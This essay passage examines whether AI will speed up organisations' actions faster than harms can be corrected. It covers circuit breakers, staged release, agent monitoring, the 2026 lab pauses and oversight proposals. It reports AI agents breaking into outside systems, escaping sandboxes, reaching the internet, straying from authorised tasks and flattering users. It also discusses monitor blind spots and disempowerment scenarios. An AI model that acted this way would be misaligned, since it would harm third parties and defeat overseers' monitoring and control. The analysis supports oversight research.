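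The boundary between the two kinds can move. Robodebt's planners avoided the need for consent by telling the cabinet that the scheme required no new legislation. An agency that skips public comment does something similar. The people whose consent is needed may also start using AI. A regulator that could use it to check an application in a day might approve harmless ones almost at once, if the law set no minimum wait and the evidence already existed.

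To test whether internal decisions speed up first, researchers would need to record when each decision was proposed and when it first had an effect. They could compare a retailer's price changes and website redesigns with its applications for building permits, before and after it adopted AI. The results would support the prediction if lead times halved for the price and website changes but hardly changed for the permits. The prediction would be wrong if both shortened equally, perhaps because permit offices adopted AI as quickly as retailers did. It would also be wrong if the retailer made more internal decisions but each took as long as before. The code study found nearly this pattern for changes that people examined carefully, but changes that skipped human review went through faster.

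Researchers could study AI's effect on rulemaking without knowing which rules AI had helped to write. The Department of Transportation announced to its staff on a known date that it planned to use AI, so researchers could compare all its later rules with those of departments that adopted AI more slowly. They would have to separate rules that went through public comment from rules that skipped it, and allow for the staff the department had lost. If the time before a proposed rule was published fell sharply while the time from then to the final rule stayed near 401 days, the waits that depend on outsiders would not have shortened. If both fell, researchers would need to check whether officials were reading comments faster or had stopped asking for them.

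## What changes when action speeds up more than correction

The worry about AI and institutional speed rests on two premises. The first is that people have kept powerful organisations under tolerable control partly because those organisations were slow. The second is a forecast that AI will speed up what organisations do more than it speeds up noticing and repairing harm. If both are true, more harm will be complete before anyone can respond.

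The historical claim, the forecast and the conclusion each need different evidence. Some critics may deny the history or doubt the forecast. Others may accept both but still reject the conclusion, because people can repair some harms long after they begin.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Slowness helped people control organisations | Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs; thalidomide; Robodebt; waiting periods |
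| AI speeds up action more than correction | Code review at software companies; AI in rulemaking; break-ins by AI agents |
| More harm will be complete before anyone responds | Medicines withdrawn after launch; social media ranking; the rollback of GPT-4o |

The drug lag is relevant to a separate question, whether losing the slowness would be bad overall. Some American patients probably died because drug review was slow, and faster institutions also deliver good changes sooner. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument about harm and still want institutions to speed up.

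### A century of change in ten years

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a detailed case for the forecast. In its thought experiment, all the discoveries and technologies of 1925 to 2025 arrive in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

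MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up while human thinking and institutions' schedules do not. If everything sped up tenfold, including people's thoughts, the same events would simply happen sooner. They compare asymmetric acceleration to a century of normal technical progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

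The missile crisis is an imperfect example because its length depended largely on how long leaders took to think, exchange messages and wait for ships. Faster technical progress would not necessarily have cut it to 31 hours, but would more plausibly have made such crises more frequent. In the compressed history, nuclear close calls come more than once a year, and governments have only months to agree on rules for one weapon before the next arrives.

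The forecast depends on how fast AI can add to research. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If the trends of early 2025 continued, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year once it matched human effort, because efficiency was improving tenfold a year and the supply of chips for running AI was growing two and a half times. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over those ten years. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, so they think such rapid progress is more likely than not, even after allowing for slow experiments.

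Physical work is the obvious difficulty. Drug trials would still take about as long as before, and companies would still have to build factories and persuade people to buy their products. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster progress in mathematics and computing than in drug development or particle physics. They argue that rapid progress in some fields could add up to a century's worth even if others stood still. That may be right about technology as a whole, but progress would be uneven across fields. AI could greatly shorten the time a government needs to recalculate everyone's benefits, while hardly changing the time a manufacturer needs to put a kettle in every home.

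MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress. They also think AI advisers might help leaders considerably, although the leaders would still have to understand the advice and act on it.

### How much faster correction has to become

The kettle with the loose handle shows how far correction could fall behind the rollout before more people were hurt. The original rollout took 36 months, correction took 24, and 800 people were injured. If AI made the rollout ten times faster, it would take 3.6 months.

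| Speed of correction | Correction time, in months | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 | 2,220 |
| Twice as fast | 12 | 1,020 |
| Three times as fast | 8 | 620 |
| Ten times as fast | 2.4 | 80 |

If the company moved ten times faster, regulators would have to work only about two and a half times faster to keep injuries at 800. So for a single product whose harm continues until someone stops it, action can speed up much more than correction without causing more harm.

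But if the company also launches ten times as many products, regulators would have to correct each fault ten times faster and finish ten times as many cases a year to keep injuries per year at the old level. Correction also has to be much faster when harm becomes final on a fixed date. If AI cuts the time before that date from 12 months to 1.2, a correction that used to take 10 months has to become more than eight times faster to finish in time.

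In the last row of the table, speeding up both the rollout and its correction tenfold cuts injuries from 800 to 80 because kettle owners still pour water at their usual pace. If they also made tea ten times as often, there would be 800 injuries again, so the row is consistent with the point that uniform acceleration would change nothing.

### When the people correcting harm also use AI

Regulators, journalists and safety teams can use AI too, and in some tasks it has already made them much faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after another two and a half hours. This was far quicker than the 55 days OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing before the Hugging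 Face break-in. But about nine-tenths of the time taken to stop the run came after a person had started reviewing it, so instant detection would have saved at most 15 minutes.

Human attention also limits how many warnings a company can examine. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of its AI's work each week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all the records. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident producing 5,000 flags could take years to clear at this rate. Reading 50 flags a week would take 100 weeks, though a company in an emergency would presumably assign more people.

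Oversight may still work when people review only a tiny share of the records, since most of the work is presumably harmless and a good monitor would pass on the records that matter. But it is hard to know whether the monitors are good, because they may share blind spots with the agents they watch. Anthropic also has not extensively tested the stages in which software summarises the flagged records and people review them.

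AI helps least when people already know about the harm and won't act. Better software could have found Robodebt's errors sooner and drafted the legal advice in an afternoon, but the government defended the scheme for years after newspapers exposed it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while legislatures usually take years to pass major laws. Rules can become outdated as a result. For example, some apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so capable systems may fall below the limit.

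Sienicki and Sienicki point out that slow responses do not imply a widening gap between what AI can do and what safeguards can handle. A regulator might always be a year behind, which is bad but stable. The gap widens only if new capabilities add to the demands on safeguards faster than people can improve the safeguards. Some protections, such as a filter on what a model will answer, can change within days without a new law.

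People who run AI companies have publicly accepted that institutions are too slow. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who should be defending his forest but takes a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts the forest down (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both men know the technology well, but they also have a commercial interest in public beliefs about how powerful it is.

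### Whether slowness did the protecting

A harder objection to the historical premise is that organisations behaved tolerably because people could sue them, punish their managers or refuse to cooperate. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an Arbital article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, helps to separate speed from these other limits. It goes through the abilities that might make an AI dangerous and discusses which of them corporations have.

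Like Robert Miles, Yudkowsky thinks corporations excel at work that many people can share but are no faster than their employees. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But in a Go match in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better than its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Corporations also cannot redesign their employees' minds, or copy a good employee into a perfectly cooperative team. An advanced AI might do all of this, and might act before people could react.

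Speed is therefore only one item on a long list, and Yudkowsky also describes restraints on corporations that have little to do with it. An executive may forgo company profit because she fears being prosecuted herself. Employees have their own interests and may balk at an extreme plan. Every corporation also has to deal with governments, rivals and trading partners whose staff think as fast as its own. Yudkowsky rejects the inference that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than corporations, because these restraints come from corporations being made up of people.

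The record partly supports the objection. Officials failed to act on decades of asbestos warnings, and General Motors turned against leaded petrol for commercial reasons. Delay achieved little unless somebody had the authority or a motive to use the extra time, as merger reviewers do.

Acting slowly still limits the damage done before anyone corrects it. At the old pace of review, Robodebt would have pursued far fewer people, even with the same unlawful rule and obstinate ministers. The slow growth of CFC sales limited the damage to the ozone layer before any chemist suspected a danger. The objection explains well what ended these harms, but it is much weaker at explaining how large they had become by then.

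Liability could still deter harm if decisions became much faster, because a manager can fear a lawsuit before she acts. When AI agents make the individual decisions, this works only if the law makes some person or company answerable for them. Consent is a less secure protection where nobody has to ask for it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders who disagree with most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. If the need for consent provided most of the protection in the past, AI development already largely lacks that protection.

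### Institutions that no longer need people

Human labour slows organisations down, but it also gives workers the power to refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on those people. States need taxpayers and obedient soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work, people lose this leverage along with their jobs, even if they can still vote. The paper compares this to *rentier states*, which live on income from oil or other resources and so have less need to keep taxpayers content.

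This argument applies even when each decision is slow. A government could replace its clerks over twenty years, with a public consultation before each step, and still end up needing nobody's cooperation. A compulsory delay before each step would not prevent that. Speed makes the problem worse because it gives a society less time to develop cultural "antibodies", the habits and norms that resist harmful influences. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, since people would need influence to win it back.

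Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their say in government may protest, organise and change the law, as they have with earlier technologies. He thinks it implausible that a society would move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and he expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist.

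Jedlička is surely right that people will react, but the effect of their reaction depends on when it comes. A strike loses much of its power once the employer has replaced the strikers. Early opposition could therefore protect people's influence where the same opposition ten years later would fail. The record of people refusing to take part in harmful work is also mixed, since nearly all the staff of the Tuskegee study kept working.

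Whether laws can protect people after their labour has lost its value may depend on how much the AI would lose in a conflict. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions which work by making conflict harmful to the AI protect humans, as the weaker side, only if the AI's losses from the conflict and from no longer having humans add up to more than the share of resources humans need. Suppose humans need 10 units, and the AI would lose 6 without them and 7 from the conflict itself. The total of 13 is enough to protect them. If robots replace most human work and the 6 falls to 1, the total is 8, and the AI would gain by taking the humans' share. A law that still bound the AI would protect people even then, but only if whoever enforced it remained willing and able to do so.

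The condition assumes an AI that pursues its own advantage. An AI that cared about people would not want to take their share, and a government of people who use AI might not either. The paper's point about enforcement also applies to such a government, because citizens it no longer needs would have to rely on its goodwill or on courts it could not ignore.

### Sudden, diffuse and irreversible harm

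*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes control as a repeated loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Any of these steps can fail. People may rely on outdated figures, hesitate too long, or act at the wrong moment. Both the step that fails and the effect of a shorter correction window depend a good deal on the kind of harm.

Sudden, visible harm is easy to notice. Knight Capital's staff saw the unwanted trades building up, and ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery within days. Faster action makes such harm worse mainly because more of it happens while people decide what to do. In OpenAI's incident, 168 minutes passed between misbehaviour and shutdown. An agent that took a harmful action every ten seconds could take about 1,000 in that time, and one ten times faster could take about 10,000. A faster shutdown would directly reduce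 the harm, as would a control that does not wait for a person.

Some of this harm is easy to reverse because software can be rolled back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But restoring an earlier version of a program does not undo what the program has already done to other people's systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that off switches and rollbacks might not work well for AI agents, which can act at superhuman speed and through other agents.

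Sensing is usually the weak step when harm is slow and diffuse. A shorter lead time changes little if nobody would have predicted the harm, and even a slow rollout may finish before researchers can measure the effect. Frequent changes do more damage because they make the evidence obsolete. Suppose a study of a social media feed takes 30 months from start to publication. If the company changes its ranking every three months, the results describe a feed ten versions old. If AI lets the company make a substantial change every week, the feed they describe is about 130 versions old. Studies of asbestos workers went out of date similarly.

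Small harms can also combine. Jedlička summarises a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI gradually weaken society until it collapses. Correcting each harm within a few years might then not be enough if new harms arrived faster than institutions recovered from old ones.

When harm is irreversible, as with a missile launch, the lead time may be the only time available for correction. Shortening it is most dangerous in these cases, provided someone was using it to question the decision. Kennedy's advisers used their time during the missile crisis to argue over alternatives, much as Kelsey used her review to ask Merrell for evidence.

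The same organisation may need different speeds for different actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the example of security software that cuts an infected computer off from its network before a person can approve it. If the software is wrong, staff can reconnect the computer, whereas waiting for approval could let an intruder take more data. If the software permanently deleted the computer's files just as quickly, staff could not recover them after a mistake.

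## Ways to slow action or speed up correction

A rule meant to limit fast harm can lengthen the lead time, lengthen the spread time or shorten the correction time.

| Change | Measures | What they depend on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lead time | Approval, advance notice, waiting periods | Someone who examines the proposal and can change it | Everyone waits for the benefits |
| Longer spread time | Staged release, limits on volume | Harm that shows up while few people are exposed | Most people wait for the benefits |
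| Shorter correction time | Monitoring, incident reports, automatic halts, power to stop, prepared remedies | A warning that tracks the harm, and a remedy that works | Some stops turn out to be needless |

### Approval, notice and waiting

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic reason for a longer lead time in AI, which is that developers at each stage need enough time to make sure the systems they build next will be safe. This remains true even if AI does most of the safety research, because that research also takes time.

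On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. He wants to prevent models from improving one another faster than people can follow. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, he recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

Such a wait is a deliberate bottleneck in AI development that matters little now but would matter a great deal if development became very fast. If a new generation takes four months to build, a 14-day wait adds only about 12 per cent to that time. If AI cut the time for all the other work to zero, a 14-day wait would still limit a company to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four.

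Merger reviewers can extend their 30-day wait, but nobody outside Anthropic can extend its 14-day wait. Under Amodei's proposed law, public agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

Delay also withholds benefits. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people should seriously consider slowing AI, and lists technologies that societies have already held back out of caution. One of her examples is the FDA's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether the trials would have succeeded. But if they had offered even a one-in-ten chance of preventing a tenth of those deaths for 20 years,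 the ban led to an expected 100,000 deaths.

A delay that covers only some uses of a model holds back fewer of its benefits. For example, Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts the use of a model to build other models, so it need not stop a hospital from using that model to read scans.

### Staged release and limits on volume

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new product to a small share of users and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an online service has 10 million users, and an update harms one in 10,000 of them each week. The company notices the problem after 20 cases and needs another week to withdraw the update. If everyone gets the update at once, the first 20 cases appear in about three and a half hours, and 1,000 more people are harmed during the following week. If 1 per cent of users get it first, the first 20 cases take two weeks to appear, but only ten more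 people are harmed in the week after that. The staged release therefore harms 30 people instead of 1,020, despite the slower detection.

The method works badly for rare harms. If the update harms one user in a million each week, the small group produces one case every ten weeks, and the company will probably have released the update to everyone before it sees a pattern. A trial can also measure the wrong thing, as when OpenAI's test users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. And the people at risk may not be users, as when agents still in testing broke into Hugging Face.

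Developers can also train models in stages. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and did smaller runs first to check the model's behaviour and the company's own safeguards.

Limiting volume restricts how much a decision can do before someone checks the results. If Robodebt had sent only 1,000 notices a week until officers had verified a sample, it would have sent about 13,000 in three months, compared with 260,000 at the full rate. With fewer notices, newspapers might have taken longer to spot the errors, so the limit would have needed the officers' check as well. Software also has to enforce the limit, and Knight Capital's did not.

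### Circuit breakers in the stock market

The best-tested automatic measure is the circuit breaker for the whole American stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent below the previous day's close, trading halts for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next day. In 2010 the lowest threshold was 10 per cent, which the flash crash did not reach, and regulators later tightened the rule. Rosenbacke and colleagues value such a rule because people write it while they are calm, so nobody has to decide during a panic.

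The 7 per cent limit halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to COVID-19.

| Date | Time of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., as the market opened | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

A trading limit that investors know in advance could make a fall worse. An investor who expects trading to stop at 7 per cent may hurry to sell at 6 per cent, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. It seemed to occur in China in January 2016, after the country introduced a 15-minute halt at 5 per cent and an end to the day's trading at 7 per cent. On 4 January the market reached the first limit, reopened, and fell to the second within minutes. It did the same on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the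 rule. With only two percentage points between the limits, investors had good reason to fear being unable to sell after the first halt. But prices might have fallen just as fast without any limits, since investors were already alarmed.

The American halts are weak evidence about the magnet effect. On three of the four days, the market opened so far down that it reached the 7 per cent limit within five minutes, which left little time for selling to speed up. On 16 March the index closed one percentage point short of the 13 per cent limit, so any pull from that limit was not strong enough to bring the index down to it. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed trading, but its members had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know how trading would have gone on those days without halts.

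### A delay of 350 microseconds

The American stock exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through about 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay is meant to give the exchange time to update its prices before fast traders can profit from out-of-date ones.

Suppose a pension fund has an order on IEX to buy shares at the midpoint, currently $10.01, between the best offers to buy and sell across all exchanges. Prices then drop on other exchanges, and the midpoint falls to $9.99. Without the cable's delay, a fast trader who saw the drop before IEX did could sell to the fund at $10.01, two cents too high. The cable delays the trader's order but not the new prices IEX receives, so IEX has lowered the fund's price to $9.99 by the time the order arrives.

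The fund does not have to become faster, because the exchange updates its order automatically. The protection depends only on relative speed, so the same delay would be useless if a person had to reprice the order.

### Alarms, stops and prepared remedies

AI companies cannot copy the stock market's rule directly, because no single number measures how much harm an agent is doing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial equivalent. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

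That reverses the default of June 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board and let the test continue. Teams now stop work when in doubt, which will produce some needless stops. Suppose the system raises 100 such alarms a year and five are real. If the teams can clear 80 per cent of the 95 false alarms within half an hour, they will pause work needlessly 19 times. If OpenAI shortened the limit to ten minutes and they could clear only 40 per cent, there would be 57 needless pauses. At four hours per pause, the shorter limit would waste another 152 hours a year and stop each of the five real incidents 20 minutes sooner. That might not be worthwhile for an agent stuck in a harmless loop, but it might be for an agent inside a hospital's network.

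OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI asks California to require developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and testing, which would impose a similar burden on its competitors.

Incident reports speed up correction when the people harmed would otherwise not know about it. Since July, OpenAI has searched its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

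Repair is also faster if somebody has prepared for it. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it had kept a copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of car recalls, which work only if the manufacturer can find every car it sold. For AI agents, they propose a register that gives each agent a named owner, a written purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. An agent whose owner had left the company would then stop on that date unless someone renewed it. These preparations don't help once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone may have copied them.

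### A supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to record, for each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, and whether the decision could still be stopped and undone. The record would cover early choices, such as which tests to run, because a release may be only the last of hundreds of decisions. Reviewers would judge how the person decided, not how things turned out. Otherwise managers might avoid difficult decisions, as a surgeon might refuse very sick patients to keep his death rate low.

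An independent supervisor inside each laboratory would have an employee's access and the power to stop certain actions, which might include starting a training run above a stated size or letting agents work outside an isolated environment. All the laboratories would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators similar access and the right to publish, but not the power to stop anything. A supervisor with that power may still not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

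The proposal's two clocks would give the public a rough measure of whether checking keeps up with building. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until a model is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose scope the team set in advance. The review would cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

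Suppose a laboratory builds a model every two months and its one review team needs three months to check each. After a year it has built six models and checked four. A second team would clear the backlog even though each check still took longer than each build. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat any ratio of checking time to building time as a danger threshold. They instead propose that each laboratory publish a rule stating which findings it must resolve before its next step.

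Laboratories could manipulate both the building time and the checking time. The paper warns that the building clock may start late and stop early, and proposes that the supervisor record each stage of the work. Starting late would make building look faster, which might impress investors but would also make the gap look worse. A laboratory that wanted to appear careful would do the opposite and count months of early experiments as building. It could shorten the checking time by dropping difficult questions from the review, or by choosing a team that did not understand the model well enough to ask them. It could also avoid starting either clock by calling a new model a minor update. The supervisor would keep the original logs and publish any change in the counting rules, which should expose crude tricks but not a shallow review.

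A government might abuse a power to stop work by halting a company it disliked, much as political appointees reportedly interfered in the FDA's voucher reviews. To guard against this, the proposal includes a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, a fast appeal, and a published reason for every override. But if the stop lapses because the independent body fails to act in time, the dangerous work resumes by default, much as the 1938 drug law let a drug go on sale if the FDA didn't act.

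Nobody has tried the whole scheme. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with fifty older safeguards, from referees to quarantine, but they chose these to illustrate their argument and acknowledge that no theory proves their measures would work. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. The first step, publishing the record and the clocks, would at least be easy to test, because one laboratory could do it without slowing its work.

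### The pauses of 2026

AI developers delayed several pieces of work in 2026 without a law requiring it.

| Work delayed | Length | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | From 23 July | Searching records of earlier tests |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Strengthening and attacking its own research environments, and monitoring more of its work |
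| OpenAI's training and use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Having agents try to escape, and repairing the flaws they found |
| Anthropic's initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Moving staff to security and monitoring, and fixing over 18,000 security issues |

Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In these environments, a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks.

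The August pause "did not halt all research", as OpenAI acknowledged, and it did not make the research environments secure. In September another model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, which led to the second, wider pause.

OpenAI then set teams of agents to look for ways out of their isolated environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so fixing it protected other companies too. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a separate review, including one that could have left hundreds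 of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

OpenAI therefore appears to have used the 11 days well, though most of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI itself. Agents found the flaws by searching for them, and OpenAI could have run the same search while training continued. But a model in training might then have used a flaw before anyone repaired it.

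Anthropic's delay is harder to assess. It is unclear from the count of 18,000 repairs how many were serious. METR found in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, a company working at double speed would achieve about 1.8 times as much as in the year before. METR's finding is harder for others to check because Anthropic withheld many details from the published report, partly to keep rivals from learning how to speed up.

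Neither company presents these delays as the start of a long halt. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that pacing AI means making progress slower than it could be, not stopping it.

### Whether one company can slow down alone

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused in September at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. If rivals continue, a company that pauses may lose its position without making the world safer.

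A pause by one company keeps its own agents from breaking into someone's systems while the pause lasts, whatever its rivals do. It does much less to reduce the danger that somebody will build an uncontrollable system, because a less careful company may build it instead.

Grace replies that countries have held back some valuable technologies, such as the genetic modification of people, without a treaty. This is a fair answer to the claim that restraint is impossible, but companies had committed far less money to modifying people than to AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a news site, that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months. They propose that binding stops take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed up, just as many treaties take effect only after a set number of countries have joined.

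Amodei's September essay also relied on others for any slowdown. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. Shared limits would require the US government to exempt the companies from competition law, and agreements with authoritarian governments would be harder still. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts a dispute in which a critic complained that Anthropic's safety policy had dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had been expensive for the company, including a delay to its Mythos model. By the end of November, Anthropic had gone beyond his September commitment by postponing its next training run.

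On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10.

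This would work somewhat like a circuit breaker on progress, but would rely on a less reliable measure than a share index. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit would be, who would verify that companies respected it, and what would happen to a company that did not. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, but it calculates them with internal code, so a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust them.
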